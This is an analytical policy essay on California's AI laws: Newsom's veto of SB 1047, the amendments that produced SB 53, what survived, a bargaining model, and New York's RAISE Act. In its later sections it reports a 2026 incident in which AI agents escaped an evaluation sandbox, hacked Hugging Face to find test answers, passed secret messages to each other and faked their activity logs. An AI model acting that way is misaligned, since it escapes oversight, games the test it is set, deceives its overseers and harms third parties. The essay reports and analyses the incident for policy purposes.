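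At least one of the stated reasons fits Newsom's other decisions. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists the AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. Most of them regulate a particular use of AI, such as political advertising, health insurance decisions or sexually explicit deepfakes. He probably did prefer regulating uses of AI to regulating models. It seems much less likely that he would have signed SB 1047 if it had also covered small developers, given what he had said two weeks earlier.

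Newsom could be more direct when he wanted a specific change. That same weekend, he vetoed a bill requiring human operators in large driverless trucks, a repeat of one he had rejected the year before. He said he had offered several amendments, but the bill's backers did not accept them. He mentioned no such offer in his SB 1047 message and named no terms for a new bill. He left the technical groundwork to an expert panel he announced the same day.

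## Did SB 53 answer the reasons given for the veto?

SB 53 answered only some of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. It addressed his request for a law based on evidence and his worry about innovation. But he had spent most of his veto message criticising SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. SB 53 also applies regardless of how people use a model, and it focuses even more on the largest companies. The report of the panel Newsom appointed was a better guide than the veto message to what he would sign, although it didn't indicate the cuts legislators would make in the bill's last weeks.

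### What the panel recommended

Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, mostly from academics, companies and civil society groups, and released the final version on 17 June.

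In that version, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any particular bill. Their advice was still specific enough for a legislator to draft from:

- Companies should disclose more about their safety practices, their security and their tests before release, and also about where they get training data and how people use their models.
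- Outsiders should assess the risks too, because developers can't fully understand such a new technology by themselves. Researchers who test a company's model should have legal protection.
- Legislators should consider protecting whistleblowers who report a danger in good faith, even if the company has broken no law. The panel left open whether to protect contractors, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.
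- Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to. The list of reportable incidents should be narrow at first, so that trivial reports don't hide important ones.
- The state should not rely on computing power alone to decide which models to regulate, and tests based on a company's size are "generally undesirable". It should be able to update its thresholds and replace them with other measures.

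None of the report's eight principles called for a duty of care, lawsuits after a disaster or a shutdown requirement.

The report also came closest to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had wanted. One section describes what had changed since the veto, including that models reasoned better and needed less computing power to reach a given level of performance. After the March draft, the panel strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power and added evidence of danger, such as OpenAI's statement in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

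### How SB 53 grew in July and shrank by September

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a placeholder that only stated the legislature's intent. At the end of February, he added two relatively uncontroversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Newsom had criticised neither, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0.

Three weeks after the panel finished, Senator Scott Wiener added requirements for published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports to SB 53. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the changes as drawing on the panel's recommendations. He also gave the attorney general the power to update the definition of a covered developer.

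The Assembly's privacy committee then made the bill stricter. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) lists the amendments Wiener accepted for the hearing on 16 July. The main one required yearly third-party audits, as New York's bill did, starting in 2030 because few companies yet offered them. The panel's arguments supported such audits, and Bennett compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Other amendments required developers to disclose their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and whether they could shut a model down, and lowered the number of casualties that counted as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

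The same committee limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently suggested. The committee's reasoning was odd, because Bennett cited the panel's warning that computing power was an imperfect test, then proposed a test of company size, which the panel had also warned against. But the committee wanted to spare start-ups, and the panel had accepted that a revenue threshold could make sense for that purpose.

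Most of the cuts came at the end of the session. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills advance, released SB 53 on 29 August with weakening amendments, and another round followed on 5 September. A second analysis, the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), explains the cuts only as an effort "to address opposition concerns". Some of the cuts match requests in a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups.

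| Provision | After the July amendments | By 5 September | Matching request in the July letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | None |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | The attorney general could do it | The Department of Technology advises the legislature | Limit the attorney general's power |
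| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks | Covers only employees responsible for these risks | Leave contractors out of the definition of "employee" |
| Misleading statements about risk | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and in good faith | Punish only intentional or reckless statements |
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its internal numbers) | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury | None |
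| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summaries go to the state in confidence | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Companies had to disclose it | No rule | None |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million | None |

The trade groups got other changes they had asked for. Wiener merged two overlapping definitions of danger, exempted information that was already public, and let companies include their transparency reports in the technical documents they already published. But he refused to give companies 60 days to fix a violation before facing a fine, and still required them to justify any redactions. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies continued to oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

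The change to incident reporting had practical consequences in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The Assembly passed the final bill on 12 September by 57 to 7, and the Senate passed it the next day by 29 to 8. The bill received nine more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had, though voters had elected a new Assembly in between.

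### What did the governor's office want?

Wiener had more guidance for SB 53 than the veto message. His communications director, Erik Mebust, said the late changes came out of discussions that included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener also talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

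Who asked for which cut is still mostly unknown. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that Wiener could not recall many of the details a few days after the bill passed. When the newspaper asked his staff who was involved in individual edits, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. So the governor's office helped shape the text, but nobody has said publicly whether it wanted the audits removed or the revenue threshold raised.

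*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) is little help in answering this question because it does not mention SB 1047, smaller models or high-risk uses. In it, Newsom called the panel's report a "roadmap" and praised SB 53 for building on it. He said the law would help the state monitor and respond to safety incidents, and presented it as a balance between innovation and public safety.

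Two of the signing message's six paragraphs are about the federal government. Newsom praised a provision that lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of its own incident-reporting rules, and he asked legislators to align SB 53 with any federal standards that were at least as protective. He had not raised this concern in the veto message, where he defended California's right to act alone. But OpenAI had written to him asking that companies following federal or international frameworks be treated as complying with state law. SB 53 grants a much narrower version of that request.

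### Testing the veto message, reason by reason

Newsom's objection to using size as a test is the hardest to reconcile with SB 53. The new law dropped SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold but kept its computing threshold, and it reserved the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends $150 million of its investors' money on computing to train a model above the threshold. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full. SB 53 requires the company to publish a short description of the model, report serious incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but does not require a safety framework. Neither bill covers a small, specialised model below the threshold, however dangerous it is.

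As computing gets cheaper, companies will be able to train models above the threshold for less than $100 million. SB 1047 would not have covered those models, but SB 53 will because it dropped the cost test. However, developers with modest revenue will still have only the lighter duties, so on balance SB 53 moved away from what Newsom had asked for.

Wiener can't have overlooked the problem, because the Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted Newsom's words about smaller models in their July letter. They raised the issue again in September, citing the panel. They probably wanted to exempt some large models rather than cover small ones, since they also complained that the bill would "capture all big foundational models". By then, the revenue threshold had gone up fivefold. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so whatever he thought of size as a test, it was not enough to make him veto a bill.

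SB 53 also did little about the false sense of security that Newsom feared. The panel warned that people may mistake published test results for assurances of safety, and SB 53 produces more of those results. However, the law arguably offers the public less assurance, because it makes companies explain how they manage risks without setting a standard they must meet.

**SB 53 ignored Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings.** A company has the same duties whether its model suggests recipes or helps run a power grid. The panel didn't pursue the idea far either. It read Newsom's request as mainly about frontier models and classed comments about regulating particular applications as out of scope. Newsom had also objected to "stringent standards" for basic functions, and SB 53 partly answers that by setting less stringent standards overall.

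Newsom got the evidence he wanted from the panel's report, and the law will produce more through incident reports and summaries of risk assessments. He got less of the flexibility he wanted. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year. Wiener's July version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but under the final law only the legislature can change the thresholds, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. In a single letter, the trade groups had endorsed Newsom's call for adaptability and objected to the attorney general's power. Companies can at least revise their own safety frameworks as the technology changes.

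SB 53 responded most fully to the worry about innovation, which Newsom had mentioned in only a few phrases. The bill has no general duty of care, no audits and no rules for computing providers, and most of its remaining requirements don't apply to small companies. At a hearing on 11 September, Wiener himself called it "very light touch".

Newsom's veto message also called for a law with safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". SB 53 requires the protocols, but its penalties are a poor match for the second request. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the computing cost, so the maximum would always have been more than $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, though the state can seek it without showing that anyone was in danger.

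Wiener therefore answered the objections that called for a lighter law or better evidence, but mostly did not address those that would have required a broader law.

### Was the panel's report a better guide?

SB 53 would have been hard to predict from the veto message alone in autumn 2024, and the panel's report would have been a much better guide.

| What SB 53 does | Predictable from the veto message? | Predictable from the panel's report? |
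|---|---|---|
| Requires published safety plans | Partly, since Newsom wanted safety protocols | Yes |
| Requires incident reports | No | Yes |
| Protects whistleblowers | No | Yes |
| Leaves out a duty of care | No | Partly, since the panel didn't propose one |
| Leaves out third-party audits | No | No |
| Reserves the main duties for companies with high revenue | No | No |
| Leaves threshold updates to the legislature | No | No |

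The report succeeded partly because Wiener waited for it and then built the bill around it, as a bill's author should when a governor has delegated the terms to a panel. Companies and trade groups also used the report. Anthropic cited its "trust but verify" principle in support of SB 53, while the Chamber of Commerce cited its warnings about company size and security when asking for changes.

Nothing in either document pointed to the changes in the last three rows, all of which made the law easier on at least some companies. Newsom's remark two weeks before the veto about a "chilling effect" on the industry was the best guide to them. This suggests that he cared much more about the burden on developers than the veto message indicated. But other people could also have influenced the late cuts. Legislators had their own reasons to satisfy the trade groups, and Wiener may have given up provisions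 that Newsom would have accepted.

### Sincere reasons or cover for industry?

The case for taking Newsom at his word is that he criticized SB 1047 for lacking an evidence base, commissioned a report to supply one, and a year later signed a bill built on it. Commissioning the report would have been a risky way to block regulation on the industry's behalf, because the prominent academics on the panel could have recommended something he didn't want, and they did argue strongly for outside assessment.

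The panel's work also suggests an innocent explanation for why Newsom accepted a computing threshold after criticising one. The panel agreed that computing power is a poor measure of risk, but a company can estimate it before training starts. The company can't know how a model will perform on safety tests until the model is built, or how widely people will use it until after release. The panel concluded that a computing threshold might work best as a first filter for developers that need a closer look. Newsom may have learned that the test he disliked was hard to replace, which would explain the 10^26 threshold but not the $500 million one.

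On the other view, the veto message was a respectable way for Newsom to reject a bill that powerful companies opposed. He objected to SB 1047's narrow coverage and so avoided saying that its requirements were too demanding. Some of the bill's supporters suspected this at the time, and SB 53's history is better evidence for it than they had then. Late cuts brought SB 53 closer to what the industry wanted, and Newsom then signed it with the same gaps in coverage that he had criticised a year earlier.

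But the industry didn't get everything it wanted, and it was divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Meta called it "a positive step", while TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. If Newsom had been acting only for the trade groups, he could have vetoed this bill too. He may also have shared the companies' worry about innovation without being pressured, as he had been warning about over-regulation since May 2024.

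The veto message was most likely sincere about evidence but misleading about priorities. Newsom probably did think that size was a crude test, but he cared more about how much the law would demand of companies. This doesn't explain the audits. In September 2026 he signed legislation that sets up a framework for independent AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). If he objected to the audits in SB 53 at all, he may only have thought it was too early to require them.

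## Which safety provisions survived the veto?

Of ten main parts of SB 1047, only CalCompute, the plan for a public computing cluster, reached SB 53 almost unchanged. CalCompute puts no duty on AI companies. Four other parts survived in weaker form and five disappeared. Broadly, SB 53 kept rules that make companies disclose information and dropped rules that would have let an outsider judge whether their precautions were good enough.

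### The two bills side by side

The table sets SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, beside SB 53, as Newsom signed it. The last two rows are additions.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, detailed enough for an outsider to check, published with redactions | Published by large developers, with no standard to meet | Weakened |
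| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | None | Dropped |
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Required for copies the developer controls | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt | Within 15 days, mostly after death, injury or catastrophe | Weakened |
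| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks | Only employees responsible for these risks | Weakened |
| Computing providers | Had to identify customers who could train a covered model | No rule | Dropped |
| Oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None; existing agencies collect reports and advise | Dropped |
| Penalties | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
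| CalCompute | A plan, if the legislature pays for it | The same, due a year later | Kept |
| False statements about safety | Banned only if they broke another law | Banned directly, with a good-faith exception | New |
| Risks from models used inside the company | No separate report | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | New |

The duty of care survives only as a reference in SB 53's opening findings, where legislators wrote that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A finding creates no legal duty, so the attorney general cannot sue to enforce this one.

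The whistleblower protections survived in narrower form. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments had left too few people eligible. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company has broken SB 53. But if the engineer reports a grave danger that breaks no law, SB 53 offers no protection, whereas SB 1047 would have.

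Employees who qualify get fairly strong protection. Once they show that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. They can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees. They keep any remedies they have under other laws.

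### What a large developer has to publish

SB 53's central document is the frontier AI framework, the company's own account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The California Legislature listed ten topics that a large developer must cover:

1. how it uses national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities;
3. what it does to reduce the risks it finds;
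4. how it reviews those risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. how it uses third parties to assess them;
6. when it updates the framework;
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. how it makes sure its staff follow the framework;
10. how it handles risks from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

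The company must review the framework every year. It can black out trade secrets and security details, but has to describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

Every frontier developer must publish a second document, the transparency report, with each new or substantially modified model. The report must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

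The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the law as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a protocol specifying precautions that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, precisely enough for a third party to check whether they had followed it.

### When a broken promise becomes a violation

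A company's framework is binding once it exists, so the company partly writes its own legal obligations. Suppose two large developers each release a model without outside testing. The first had promised in its framework that an independent laboratory would test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, so it has broken a binding commitment. The second may not have, because its framework said only that it uses outside testers "where appropriate".

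The first company has violated the law by breaking its own framework. If its transparency report also claims that the laboratory did the tests, that false statement is another violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The second company has probably violated nothing, as long as it admits that no outsiders took part. The company that promised more therefore faces the greater legal risk. Public opinion may still encourage companies to promise more, since customers and journalists can compare their frameworks.

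The first company could also have withdrawn its promise. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without the state's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As worded, the law seems to let a company change the framework, release a model the same day and explain the change almost a month later.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The law doesn't say how to count violations, so a company that broke the same promise for several models might owe several penalties.

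The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. If a smaller developer neglects its lighter duties, the attorney general would have to use another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices in general.

### Which incidents a company must report

A company has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

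- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind of incident, deception by the model, can occur without injury or property damage, and it doesn't include deception during evaluations designed to elicit it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police, within 24 hours.

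SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, which SB 1047 did not. It exempts the companies' reports from the state's public records law, so the public can't read them, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year.

### A model with several provisions

In the single-scale model, the legislature can only make a bill stronger or weaker. When a bill has several provisions, the legislature can also include some that the governor likes to make up for others that he doesn't. The illustrative values below show what each side gains or loses when a provision becomes law, with existing law scored as 0.

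| Provision | Value to the governor | Value to the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | +2 | +3 |
| Whistleblower protection | +1 | +2 |
| Incident reports | +1 | +2 |
| Audits | −2 | +4 |
| Shutdown requirement | −2 | +3 |
| Liability | −5 | +6 |
| Full bill | −5 | +20 |

The governor signs any bill that scores at least 0 for him, so he vetoes the full bill, which scores below 0. He would veto any bill that includes liability, because the three provisions he likes add up to only 4, too little to offset it. If the legislature removes liability, the other five provisions total exactly 0, so the governor signs and the legislature gets 14 of its 20 points.

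The model therefore predicts a successor with audits and a shutdown requirement, but SB 53 has neither. By the same scoring, SB 53 is worth +4 to the governor and 7 to the legislature. The result would have been the same if the governor could have struck individual provisions from the full bill and signed the rest.

One possible explanation is that the governor disliked audits and shutdown more than the table assumes. But the provisions he likes are worth 4 points to him, so he would still accept either audits or shutdown unless his dislike of it exceeded 4 points, over twice the figure in the table. Alternatively, he might have valued the first three provisions at less than 2 points in total. Nothing in the veto message supports a strong objection to audits or shutdown, and Newsom moved towards both in 2026, though the events of that year may have changed his mind.

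Another is that the governor wanted more than to be exactly as well off as before. The legislature would then have to make further cuts:

| Gain the governor insists on | What the legislature drops | Governor's score | Legislature's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Liability | 0 | 14 |
| More than 0, up to 2 | Liability and shutdown | 2 | 11 |
| More than 2, up to 4 | Liability, shutdown and audits | 4 | 7 |

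A governor could insist on a gain if he had just shown he was willing to veto a bill, or if he preferred waiting for Congress to act over the existing law. Wiener's account suggests that Newsom could negotiate for more than the bare minimum. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener described working "very hard with the governor" on a meaningful bill "that he would sign".

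The order of the cuts also roughly matches the table. SB 53 never had a shutdown requirement, though it briefly included a duty to disclose whether a company could shut a model down. Audits stayed in the bill until the last weeks of the session. This match is weak support for the model, because the model's order depends entirely on the assumption that the legislature values audits more than shutdown.

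The model also leaves out some players. Suppose a bill must also get through a committee that values each of the first three provisions at 1, and audits and shutdown at −4 each. The committee would block a bill with either of them, even if the governor would sign it, and his veto would explain only the loss of liability. This is a serious possibility, because SB 53 lost its audits when the Appropriations Committee released it. But the governor's office was also involved in the late negotiations, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

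The model also scores each provision as all or nothing, but legislators rewrote the ones that survived, and a narrow duty to report incidents is worth less to them than the broad one in SB 1047. A score of 7 out of 20 therefore probably overstates how well the legislature did.

### Other patterns in what survived

Perhaps legislators kept the provisions that required what companies were already doing. SB 53's findings support this for safety plans, since according to them the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice. A company that publishes such a plan anyway loses little when the law requires one, and may welcome a rule that binds its competitors.

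But Wiener had presented SB 1047 in much the same way, and Newsom vetoed it. The shutdown requirement also fits this explanation poorly, since it covered only copies under a developer's own control, which companies could presumably turn off already. Legislators dropped it anyway, but kept a duty to report incidents to the state that went beyond what companies had volunteered.

Cost to the state explains a few more of the changes, but the legislature was not mainly trying to save money. The Board of Frontier Models would have needed staff and would have had to approve new regulations every year. CalCompute could be the most expensive item in either bill, yet it survived, probably because both bills delayed it until the legislature funded it. But SB 53 also dropped the audits, which companies would have paid for themselves, and the shutdown requirement, which would have cost the state almost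 nothing, and it gave the Office of Emergency Services new work.

Outside judgement better explains which provisions were dropped. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care, an auditor would have examined its controls, and a board would have approved guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. None of the three survived. The provisions that did survive mostly require companies to disclose information. Two of the dropped provisions don't fit this pattern. One is the rule for computing providers, which also required companies to collect and hand over information, and the other is the shutdown requirement. Legislators may have dropped those two because they were the easiest to give up.

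### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and may at first have applied to very few models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a handful had passed its computing threshold by October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It also noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

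The law's first big test came in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The models were supposed to stay in a sealed environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

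Nobody died or was injured, and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, could have applied. The state may have been right that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, but this is less clear than it seems. KQED attributed the gap partly to the law's exception for safety evaluations, but that exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking. Later in August, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception, but the state would also have had to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which is much harder to argue.

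Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has a good case on the bill's reporting requirement, which counted a model's autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of its controls, as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The requirement applied even if no one was injured, and it had no exception for evaluations. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had risen, but it would have had a weaker argument than it has under SB 53.

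It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its release ban did not apply to models that a company was only training or reasonably evaluating. Its security duties and general duty of care did apply at that stage. A yearly auditor might have noticed the weak test environment, but might also have missed it, as OpenAI did.

Legislators don't seem to know how well companies are following the parts of SB 53 that do apply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Even if a company publishes a framework that covers all ten topics, outsiders will have trouble telling whether its staff follow it.

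### A lawsuit under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53's penalty section. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the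 state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is accurate, the state learned about most of these incidents by investigating after an attack had become public.

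The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so Bonta would have to prove 400 violations to match the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But the older laws don't require a link to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and they let him seek court orders, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. He can also use them to challenge the company's conduct, in addition to its paperwork. SB 1047's duty of care would have given him a more direct way to do that.

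### Did California trade safety away?

The day after Newsom signed SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press ran a headline saying that the law "Trades Away Safety and Liability Provisions". Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* (2025) similarly says that large developers must "simply develop and commit to their own plan". *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) criticizes California for still having no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before its release.

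Defenders of SB 53 reply that a commitment the state can enforce is better than a voluntary one, and that the law will supply evidence for stricter rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) makes the second argument. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. Making companies disclose what they know lets the state start now and correct the law as it learns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the leaders of Newsom's panel, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a defence of an approach he helped design.

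A large developer that breaks a published promise now risks a penalty specifically for doing so, but only while the promise remains in its framework. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. SB 53 would allow a company to do this, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

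The claim about evidence has held up less well. After the Hugging Face attack, most of the important information came from OpenAI's disclosures, the investigators it chose to admit, and the attorney general. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have been entitled to unredacted documents and required to assess the company's internal controls. Those audits would have been routine compliance checks rather than investigations of an attack, but OpenAI could not have set such narrow terms.

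Even Ziosi, who calls SB 53 a critical first step, says California needs stronger outside assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has also called for a stronger SB 53. The attack helped produce proposals for stricter rules, though the evidence behind them came mostly from outside SB 53's reporting system. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes one of these proposals, a bill from Bonta and a state senator, as setting "speed limits" for AI.

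The charge is therefore strongest on incident reports and audits, where the cuts removed information that the state needed within a year. It is weaker on liability, because nobody knows whether a duty of care would have made OpenAI's tests safer. Some of SB 53's evidence may also be in the confidential summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The office's first yearly report on incidents, due from January 2027, won't settle the question, because it will cover only what companies and the public reported and the office reviewed.

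## What happens when a governor can rewrite a bill instead of vetoing it?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he could not send back a version he would have signed, so Wiener had to start again the next year. The governors of New York and Illinois can propose new text for a bill that has already passed. Hochul used this power to replace most of the RAISE Act with the wording of SB 53. Pritzker had a more formal version of the power but signed Illinois's bill without using it.

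### Signing a bill on a promise

New York's legislature usually waits to deliver a bill until the governor asks for it (Lewis 2023). The governor then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law, except around the end of the year, when it dies after 30 days. Governors can therefore put off a difficult bill for months and negotiate when time is short.

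A governor who dislikes part of a bill can offer to sign it if legislators promise to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from the New York government watchdog Reinvent Albany, gives a hypothetical example. The limit on donations to candidates for governor is $18,000, and the legislature passes a bill to cut it to $2,000. The governor signs the bill after legislators agree to raise the new limit to $12,000 in the next session.

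Until the amendment passes, the limit is $2,000. The deal isn't legally binding, so legislators could keep the law they wanted, but Reinvent Albany knows of no chapter amendment that the legislature blocked. Legislators who broke a promise would presumably get vetoes the following year instead of deals.

These deals are common. City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, reported on 19 December that Hochul had signed 713 bills and vetoed 140 that year. Most of the prominent bills she signed that day came with agreed changes.

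### What the governor gains by making the offer

In the worked example, with the existing law at 0, the legislature at 10 and the governor at 4, a governor who can only sign or veto ends up with a law at 8. Chapter amendments add two steps:

1. The legislature passes a bill.
2. The governor proposes a replacement.
3. The legislature agrees, and the replacement becomes law, or it refuses.
4. If the legislature refuses, the governor signs the original bill or vetoes it.

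If the legislature passes a bill with a strictness of 10 and refuses the governor's replacement, the governor will veto the bill, because the governor accepts nothing above 8. The legislature prefers almost any stricter law to the old one, so the governor can propose 4 and get it, whereas an ordinary veto power would have produced 8.

However, this works only on a bill the governor would really veto. If the legislature had passed 7.9, the governor would have preferred signing it to vetoing it, so legislators could have refused the replacement and kept their bill. A legislature that knows exactly what the governor will accept can therefore protect itself by asking for slightly less than that limit. If it asks for too much, it ends up with 4, which is better than the 0 it would get after an ordinary veto.

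Legislators rarely know for certain whether a governor will carry out a veto threat. Suppose they have passed a bill at 8 and the governor demands 4. Giving in yields a utility of −6. Refusing yields −2 if the governor is bluffing and −10 if not, so they should refuse if they think a bluff is more likely than not. In City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021), Linda Rosenthal, an Assembly member from Manhattan, said vetoing a bill that protects vulnerable people or animals is "not a good look", which gives legislators a reason to hold out. Brad Hoylman, then a state senator, called the process "a game of chicken until the very end".

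The legislature can also make a counter-offer. After it has passed a bill at 10, both sides would do at least as well with any law between 4 and 8 as with a veto. Where they settle in that range depends on which side would lose less if the bill died.

### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The version that passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes that harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a biological weapon. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate also required yearly audits and protected whistleblowers, but neither provision is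 in the final law.

The bill passed on 12 June by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Both majorities were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but as in California, legislators still bargained as if a veto would be final.

By the time Hochul acted on the RAISE Act in December, she had California's SB 53 as an alternative. When the RAISE Act passed in June, Wiener had not yet added requirements for safety plans and incident reports to SB 53. Newsom signed the finished bill in September, and AI companies then urged New York to copy it.

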